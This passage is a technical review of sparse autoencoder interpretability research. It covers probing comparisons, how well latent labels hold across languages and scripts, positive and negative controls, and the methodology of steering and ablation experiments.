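Harmful intent might be a concept that SAEs handle badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard classifiers fitted to the model's activations.

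With so many dictionaries available, at least one might beat the standard methods on a given test set by luck. The study therefore chose the method with the best validation score for each task and only then checked its test score, as a practitioner would. It did this both with and without SAE detectors among the options. When training data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE detector had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE detectors slightly lowered the average test score.

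Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour a small set of meaningful latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. None of these conditions gave SAE detectors a meaningful average advantage.

The study tested shifted data on eight tasks with 300 test examples each. Three tasks had test prompts in a different language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two came from an existing set of deliberately difficult language tests. Validation data from the original distribution can't be used to predict performance on shifted data, so the study compared one SAE detector directly with logistic regression on the activations. Logistic regression generally did better.

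To find out why, the researchers took three of the tasks on which the SAE detector had done badly and had a language model rank the detector's eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. For spotting the phrase "living room", a latent for mentions of living rooms ranked first and one for scientific equipment ranked last. Keeping only the top latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for one of the difficult language tests, so some of the other latents had been lowering the scores. For the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports that pruning raised the score by 0.077 but concludes that all eight latents are needed, which would only make sense if the score had fallen.

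The comparison slightly favours the standard methods, because the researchers chose the layer on which those methods did best. A reader raised this in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an online summary by Kantamneni and Engels, and was told that the point was correct but probably made little difference. The study is also not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of a Gemma 2 9B model. Still, the study covers a broad range of tasks, so harmful intent was probably not an unlucky choice of task for DeepMind's study.

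Dictionary width made little difference to the scores, but dictionaries with a higher L0 did better. A weak result from a dictionary with a low L0 may therefore improve with a higher L0.

### Labels across languages, scripts and rewordings

A researcher who searches a dictionary by label assumes that the label describes what the latent does on their own prompts. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. Software can convert text exactly from one script to the other without changing the language, wording or meaning.

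The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary fired on the last token. The table gives the overlap between the active latents of the two texts in each pair (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), averaged over all layers.

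| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

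Changing the script had the smallest effect, followed by wording and then language. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so the effect of language could well be larger for other pairs. Sentences that shared only their meaning had an overlap of 0.39, three times the value for unrelated sentences, which suggests that many latents respond to meaning. The main analysis used 16,384 latents with a low L0. Dictionaries with 262,144 latents gave lower overlaps but nearly the same pattern. The pattern was also similar with a higher L0, in smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B.

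Karne then tested the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with automatically written labels. The test covered latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "musical instruments". If such a label is right, the latent should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on those versions.

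| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents failed to fire on the Serbian sentences about four times as often as on the English paraphrases, and nothing in the labels indicated this. The gap is an upper bound, because Karne selected latents that fired on English and Russian. That selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, which was almost absent at layer 16 but reached a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53. Miss rates were highest for the forms that are probably rarest in web text. The cause could be the model or the dictionary, since both were probably trained on little Serbian in Cyrillic.

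A miss doesn't always mean that a latent failed to recognise its concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In one clear miss, a latent labelled "mice" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice. A less convincing miss involved a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" and a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, because the label didn't explain well why the latent fired even on the English version.

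The test has other limits. It covered only the last token, so a latent that fired in the middle of a Serbian sentence but not at the end counts as a miss. Karne acknowledges that a more general latent might have fired in place of the missing one. The larger dictionaries appear only in the overlap analysis, so the miss rates for labels apply only to a width of 16,384.

### Word cues and "reasoning features"

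Latents can also fire on text that lacks the concept because they track a word that usually accompanies it. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by picking latents that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, but these solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents respond to more than these cues.

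They first give a theoretical reason to expect a problem. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where *v*₁ is the direction of a recurring cue and *g* is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, representing the different ways of expressing the same reasoning. An L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks the value along each direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *g* covers 100 directions and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The rest has a typical value of only 0.1 in each direction, so most of it falls below the cutoff of 0.2 and only about 1% of its squared length survives. The two parts were equally large on average, but the latents represent mostly the cue. Ma and colleagues present this as a motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

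For the experiments, they define a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria. It fires more on reasoning than on other text, it stays silent on non-reasoning text that merely contains typical phrases, and it keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic. They tested this in four steps:

1. Choose the 100 latents that best separate reasoning from ordinary web text, by the difference in average values measured in standard deviations.
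2. Find the words and short phrases on which each latent fires most strongly in the reasoning text. Insert a few of them into ordinary text and measure how much the latent's values rise.
3. For latents that barely react, ask a language model to guess what pattern they detect. Have it write non-reasoning text with that pattern, and paraphrase the reasoning texts on which the latent fired most strongly.
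4. Run these texts through the original model. Non-reasoning text counts as a false positive if the latent reaches more than half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the latent stays below 5% of that value.

The researchers did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Depending on the combination, inserting a few words had at least a small effect (a rise of 0.2 standard deviations) on 45% to 90% of the candidate latents. The researchers classified each latent by whichever of several insertion methods affected it most, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 combinations reported in the main text, 614 of 1,400 candidates (44%) showed a strong effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

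None of the 248 latents examined in the later steps met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given". The cutoffs in step 4 make the individual counterexamples fairly convincing, but the language model had up to ten rounds to find them and also made the final classification. The main text doesn't report testing the procedure on a latent known to track its concept, so it isn't clear how often such a latent would pass.

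Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents chosen by comparing activations on two kinds of text. They acknowledge that a latent may combine a word cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. The result is strong evidence that this way of choosing latents is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models lack features for reasoning.

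### Three senses of generalisation

"This latent generalises" can mean that the latent covers the whole concept, stays accurate when prompts change, or doesn't fire on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give definitions that help distinguish these meanings. They treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the set of inputs on which a latent, or a group of latents, fires. Detection requires the latents to fire on every example of the concept, but allows them to fire on other things too. Separation also requires that they don't fire on any other example in the data. Approximation also counts errors outside the data, including firing in regions of activation space with no examples.

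Suppose activations were single numbers, with examples of the concept between 4 and 5 and all other examples between 0 and 1. A latent that fires above 0.5 detects the concept but does not separate it from the other examples. One that fires above 2 does both, but it would also fire at 50, a value unlike anything in the data. A detector could avoid this by requiring two latents to be active at once, one that fires above 3.5 and one that fires below 5.5.

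A latent that perfectly separates examples of a concept from other prompts in one dataset may still make mistakes on new prompts. Suppose it fires when its value is above 2. It will miss a translated example with a value of 1.5, and it will wrongly fire on a prompt that only resembles the concept but has a value of 3. To test robustness, a researcher has to add changed prompts to the data and measure separation again.

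| Meaning of "generalises" | Prompts needed to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole concept | Examples of the concept in many forms | Content latents that miss sentences in Serbian Cyrillic |
| Stays accurate when prompts change | Changed examples and near misses | Detectors of harmful intent that do worse under new jailbreaks |
| Stays silent on unfamiliar inputs | Text unlike any used before | The latent for islands and beaches that fires on nested Python code |

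A single latent is bad at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, however far the input is from it, and a JumpReLU latent does the same with a different threshold. In a TopK SAE, a long jailbreak could also activate enough other latents to push the relevant one out of the top *k*.

Zhang and colleagues also prove when a single ReLU latent could separate a concept *C* from all other examples *D*:

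$$\mathrm{conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

The theorem requires that one flat boundary can divide the concept's examples from the others. When this holds, a suitable latent could exist, but training may not find it. DeepMind's linear probe found a nearly perfect boundary of this kind for harmful intent, so the geometry of those activations did not rule out a single good latent. SAE training, which rewards sparse reconstruction, still did not produce one.

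### Building a prompt set

A useful test set changes one property of a prompt at a time, so that a failure can be traced to that property. If every new prompt differs in wording, language, format and topic at once, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it. The table gives an example for a latent that supposedly fires on requests for help with forgery.

| Change | Test prompt | Should the latent fire? |
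|---|---|---|
| None | "Explain how to forge a prescription." | Yes |
| Wording | "What would I need to do to fake a doctor's note for medicine?" | Yes |
| Language | The original request in Serbian | Yes |
| Format | The original request as the third item in a numbered list | Yes |
| Topic | "Explain how to forge a concert ticket." | Yes |
| Near miss: same topic, different intent | "Explain how pharmacists spot a forged prescription." | No |
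| Near miss: same words, different task | "How many words are in 'Explain how to forge a prescription'?" | No |

Each kind of change should also appear in harmless prompts. If only the harmful prompts come in numbered lists, a detector can succeed by recognising lists, just as a detector could have used question marks in DeepMind's early data. After testing the changes one at a time, it is worth combining them on some prompts, because a latent may still work after either a translation or a rewording but fail after both.

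To create further near misses, a researcher can follow Ma and colleagues in listing the words on which the latent fires most strongly and inserting them into unrelated text. The researcher can also add a few texts that resemble neither the positive nor the negative examples, such as code or poetry, to test whether the latent fires on unfamiliar inputs.

Someone who doesn't know the latent's values should then check that every prompt still has the right label. This matters most for paraphrases and translations, where the meaning can shift. In Karne's study, native speakers corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases. For labels taken from a public directory, the checker should also confirm that each positive prompt contains the labelled concept.

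The prompts used to choose latents should be of different kinds from those used in the final test. A random split of one collection puts the same templates and jailbreaks in both sets, and DeepMind's combinations of about 20 latents looked nearly perfect on that kind of test. Keeping some phrasings, languages and jailbreaks only for the final test gives a more realistic estimate of how well the latents work on new prompts.

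The number of independent prompts is usually smaller than the number of texts. For example, 100 requests in five versions each make 500 texts but only 100 independent prompts. If a latent misses none of 100 independent requests in one version, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. With 20 requests, it could be as high as 14%. Reports should therefore give results separately for each kind of change and state the number of original requests.

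It also helps to report the miss rate at a fixed threshold along with AUROC. If translation into Serbian halves all of a latent's values, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts within Serbian stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a threshold chosen on English prompts may miss many harmful Serbian ones.

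## Checking that the method can find a feature known to be there

When a latent fails on new prompts, or a search finds no latent, the cause may be the model, the dictionary or the search. A researcher can narrow this down by running the same method on cases with a known answer. For example, the method should find a latent for a concept that the model certainly represents (a positive control) and should find none in a dictionary of random directions (a negative control).

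Medical laboratories do the same when they run a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus and on pure water. They have little reason to trust a patient's negative result if the test misses the virus in the first sample, or a positive result if it detects virus in the water.

### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own:

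$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Each *f*<sub>i</sub> is a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, *b*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its strength, usually near 1. About 20 features are active in each sample. The team trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which are the ideal settings for these data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

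When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information does not explain the other SAEs' failures.

In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to real text, where many concepts are rare. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

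These percentages count rare and common features equally. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can miss nine features in ten and still reproduce most of the variation. Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature active in about one sample in 3,200 would have an even chance of getting a latent, and about 54% of the artificial features are at least that common. TopK came fairly close to 54%, while the other three fell far short.

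The recovery rates don't apply directly to real dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues point out that their features are independent, which makes the task easier than in a real model. But the features are also unusually crowded, which makes it harder. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions typically cause interference of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 along any other feature's direction, compared with √(160/2,304) ≈ 0.26 for 160 random directions in Gemma-2-2B. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated artificial features. Its average cosine between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 with *k* = 20 and 0.83 with *k* = 100. BatchTopK reached only 0.32 and 0.49, although it explained 80% and 89% of the variance.

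### Partly random SAEs on real models

The same team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random decoder directions, so only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each decoder direction, as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

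If the usual scores measured how well an SAE had learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
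| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the best latents classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. In causal editing, a researcher replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there.

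The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it uses whichever of the three baselines did best on each score, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The study made 30 comparisons on each score, across two models, three layers and two SAE types. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for one-latent probing and in 20 for causal editing. The other comparisons showed no significant difference, but with three runs per SAE, this is weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

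The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the target attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One Llama baseline that failed to train and explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every score was between 0.49 and 0.52. The test could hardly have separated a good SAE from a bad one on Llama or at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, so only the comparison at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is informative.

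To measure interpretability, one language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. But this score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen baseline trains its encoder freely. When the encoder directions were frozen at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for a claim about when latents fire, and compared with it, training helped considerably.

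The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting directions, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

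The probing results are harder to explain away. A single latent from the frozen decoder classified texts almost as well as one from the trained SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary is part of the reason. If each latent fired at random on half of all texts, the chance that a given latent would perfectly separate eight positive from eight negative examples would be 1 in 65,536. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the size used here, about one would do so by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them on each score.

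### SAEs trained on random models

Another negative control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), while others randomised them too. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of embeddings, drawing new noise each time a token occurred.

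A language model wrote a description for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in a set of texts. Descriptions for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and both scored much better than the noise control. Results were similar with ten times as much training data and with other dictionary sizes.

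The likely reason is that even a random network computes similar activations each time it processes the same token. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a word without the model having learned anything about it. For example, the random versions of Pythia-6.9B had latents that fired on "trainers", "small" and "tasks". Latents fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

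Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average interpretability score is no evidence that SAEs have learned meaningful features from trained models. They state that it does not show that SAEs fail to learn such features. A description that predicts when a latent fires may be correct and still describe only the input text. The problem is greatest for latents that respond to a single word, and a researcher can check for it by counting the different tokens on which a latent fires.

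### A supervised dictionary as a positive control

A failed search is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether a suitable direction exists. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) dealt with this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by first building a good dictionary from labelled examples. They used GPT-2 small and the task from the earlier Alice and Bob example, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Wang and others had already identified the attention heads that perform this task, so the researchers knew where to look and what information to expect.

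They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value *v* of an attribute, the supervised feature is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_v = \bar{a}_v - \bar{a}$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one feature for each attribute, so it uses only three features. To change "Mary" to "Anna" in the model's internal representation, the researchers subtract the "Mary" feature and add the "Anna" feature:

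$$a_{edited} = a - u_{Mary} + u_{Anna}$$

Simple averages work here because the researchers chose the attributes independently when they generated the sentences. If Mary usually came first, her average would also contain information about position, and a linear regression on all three attributes would work better.

For comparison, the team replaced the activation with one from a real sentence that had the new name or word order. Editing a single supervised feature led the model to predict the same next word as this replacement more than 80% of the time, in every part of the network they tested. This is weaker evidence for the repeated name, because the predictions often agreed without any edit. The results for the other two attributes show that a sparse dictionary suited to the task exists, so if an SAE fails to find one, the problem lies in the SAE or its training.

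The SAEs trained on the task sentences could change the word order, and to a small extent the name, but needed more edits than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and some of the edits replaced nearly the whole activation. The study included a negative control, an SAE trained on the task sentences with frozen random decoder directions. It did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text SAEs, so the web-text SAEs showed no advantage over random directions on this task.

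Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may exist. The title of Makelov's June 2024 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, reports a more favourable result on the same task.

The supervised features also revealed a failure that neither rarity nor a lack of data explains. In one attention head, the repeated name and the name that should come next affected the model's answer by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the task SAEs learned latents for many of the names that should come next but for few of the repeated names. The features for the repeated names were slightly weaker. When the researchers shrank the stronger features in the activations and trained again, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. The researchers call this failure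 feature occlusion. A search through the original SAEs would have missed information that was in every sentence and that the model was using.

### Massive activations and misleading reconstruction scores

Reconstruction scores also need a control. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take extremely large values at a few tokens, often including the first token of the text. These massive activations cause the problem described earlier, in which one direction holds nearly all the variance and inflates the score. Delisle and Tan also calculate the size of the effect. Let *w* be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and let *U* be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained:

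$$U_{total} = w\,U_{dominant} + (1-w)\,U_{rest}$$

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the formula becomes

$$\frac{U_{rest}}{U_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

For their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, the ratio was about 890. Across the nine models in which Delisle and Tan checked the approximation, it was accurate to within 0.2%. They also calculated the ratio for public dictionaries:

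| Dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.02 to 1.05 |

A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary that appears to miss 10% of the variance typically misses about 21% of what lies outside the dominant direction. The two figures for Qwen-Scope differ because its makers left extreme activations out of the training data. They did not state their cutoff, but Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed only about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested. Evaluating Qwen-Scope on all tokens gives almost no information about how it performs on ordinary text. Leaving out the first token is enough for some models but not others. It reduced the dominant direction's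 share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B remained 99.7%.

The same direction can make a search for latents that control a behaviour fail. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the 50 whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. A successful edit also had to leave the preference unchanged when only a noun other than the subject changed. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate was 0%. After they removed latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where that direction is weaker, the rate was 64% to 65% with or without those latents in the ranking. These models plainly track whether a subject is singular or plural, so the initial 0% means that the method of choosing latents failed a positive control.

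### A minimum set of controls

Four controls cover the main ways in which an SAE study can go wrong. The cheapest come first:

1. Replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the behaviour on the study's own prompts. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests normally but only 40% with the reconstruction, the dictionary has lost much of what refusal depends on. Makelov and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation and the SAE's error. If the behaviour survives that, it doesn't need the part of the activation that the latents describe. Any report of explained variance should also give the figure without the dominant direction.

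2. Build a supervised direction for the same concept, for example from a difference in average activations, as in the refusal case study. Test it at the same layer, on the same prompts and with the same measured outcome as the latents. For a claim about detection, a linear probe serves the same purpose. If the supervised direction works and the latents do not, the problem is in the dictionary or the search. If both fail, the layer, the intervention or the outcome measure may be wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the SAE lacks the concept.

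3. Run the whole search on a concept whose presence is easy to verify, such as a particular word or language. It should be about as common and as strong in the activations as the target, because SAEs find common and strong features most easily. Finding a latent for French is little reassurance about a concept that occurs twice per million tokens. Researchers who train their own SAE can plant a concept instead, by adding a fixed random vector to the activations at a chosen set of tokens before training. They then know its direction, strength and frequency exactly.

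4. Repeat the analysis with a random dictionary of the same size. For a newly trained SAE, this means training the frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, each SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. With a downloaded dictionary, a researcher can at least run the search on an equal number of random directions, with thresholds set so that they fire as often as the real latents. The best random direction then gives the score that a real latent has to beat.

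## Testing whether single features control behaviour

Even with a good dictionary, an experiment can miss a latent's effect on behaviour, giving a false null. The researcher has to choose the latent, how to change it, and the layer, tokens and strength of the intervention, then measure both the target behaviour and any damage to the rest of the output. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a real effect.

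### Choosing the latents

Researchers usually pick latents by the text that activates them, using either labels or a comparison of two sets of prompts. *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and others published in 2025, compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE steering did worse than even simple baselines.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in the same year that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. They give each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the latent captures a pattern in the text the model reads, and the output score measures how clearly changing the latent affects what the model writes. Their main finding, cited in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), is that the two scores are rarely high in the same latent. Searching for latents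 by the text that activates them will therefore often return ones that have little effect on the output. After Arad and colleagues removed latents with low output scores, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. As with detectors, the final test needs different prompts from those used to select the latents.

A newer benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), shows the same gap between detection and steering. AI agents searched 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B IT to find the best one for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. The selectivity score is 100 if a latent perfectly separates texts about the concept from other texts and 0 if it does no better than chance. For steering, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expressed the concept. The steering score is the gain over the unsteered model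 or a random direction, whichever was rated higher, as a percentage of the scale.

| Latents chosen by | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3, the best agent on selectivity | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Grok 4.6, the best agent on steering | 90.11 | 31.47 |

Kimi K3's latents were nearly as selective as the expert ones but raised the rating by only 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 for the expert latents. The comparison may favour the expert latents. Some came from public steering presets, whose makers presumably chose them because they steer well. The expert latents also kept a fixed strength, while the agents' latents had to pass a fluency check that may have limited their strength. Still, the dictionary clearly contained single latents with a strong effect that a search for selective latents missed.

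### Steering, clamping and ablation

A single formula covers the common interventions. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write each one as a change in a latent's value from its current level *a* to a target τ:

$$h' = h + (\tau - a)\,d$$

As before, *h* is the activation and *d* the latent's decoder direction.

| Intervention | Target τ | Added to the activation |
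|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −*a d* |
| Mean ablation | μ, the latent's average value | (μ − *a*) *d* |
| Clamping | a fixed value *v* | (*v* − *a*) *d* |
| Steering | *a* + α | α *d* |

Zero ablation has no effect on tokens where the latent is inactive, so the test prompts have to activate it. Feature absorption makes this a particular problem, because it stops a general latent from activating on some tokens where its feature is present. For a latent that rarely activates, mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation, because its average activation over ordinary text is close to zero.

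Clamping a latent to a fixed value *v* can raise it on some prompts and lower it on others. If *v* is 3, the latent falls by 2 where its value was 5 and rises by 3 where it was inactive, so the effects may cancel when averaged across prompts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used steering instead for this reason.

The formula changes one direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some studies instead edit the latent values and replace the whole activation with the decoder's output, which also introduces the reconstruction error. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do this at every layer in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, and acknowledge that the error from each layer carries over to the next. The right baseline for such a study is the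 model with unedited reconstructions, because a comparison with the original model would mix the effects of the edit and the error.

### Choosing the layer

A public dictionary often covers only some layers, and most studies test one. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, argue that the layer that matters most differs from token to token. Recalling a fact may depend on the middle layers, for example, and completing a grammatical pattern on early ones. They estimate the importance of layer *l* for a prediction by

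$$s_l = \langle \nabla_{h_l} \log p(\text{next token}),\ h_l \rangle$$

This score is the inner product of the activation with the gradient of the next token's log-probability. It approximates how far the log-probability would fall if someone set the whole activation to zero. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and setting an activation to zero is a large change, so the score is at best a rough guide to which layers to try.

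Removing the relevant information from one token may also change little if attention in earlier layers has already copied it to other tokens.

### Where the ablation effect is measured

A latent may fire on hundreds of tokens in a collection of text, and its effect can differ greatly among them. Researchers commonly measure the effect at the token where the latent fires most strongly. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that the dictionary being tested then determines which token is used. Of five papers Noël checked, only one reports where it measured the effect, which was at a single hand-picked token.

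Noël's measure of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after zero ablation:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h')\big)$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Noël first matched latents by decoder direction across six public Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. Matched latents fired most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even when the matched directions were nearly identical (cosine above 0.9), the figure was at most 60% for any pair.

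Noël trained six SAEs for each of two Gemma models. The six started from the same random weights and differed in one training choice each, so that latents with the same number could be compared. The table shows how much of the variance in ablation effects seemed to come from latents behaving differently in different SAEs.

| Model | Each dictionary measured at its own tokens | All measured at the same tokens |
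|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring at different tokens. The exact reduction is less certain, because another reasonable rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B. The SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, and the comparison covers only latents that fired in all six dictionaries at a common token.

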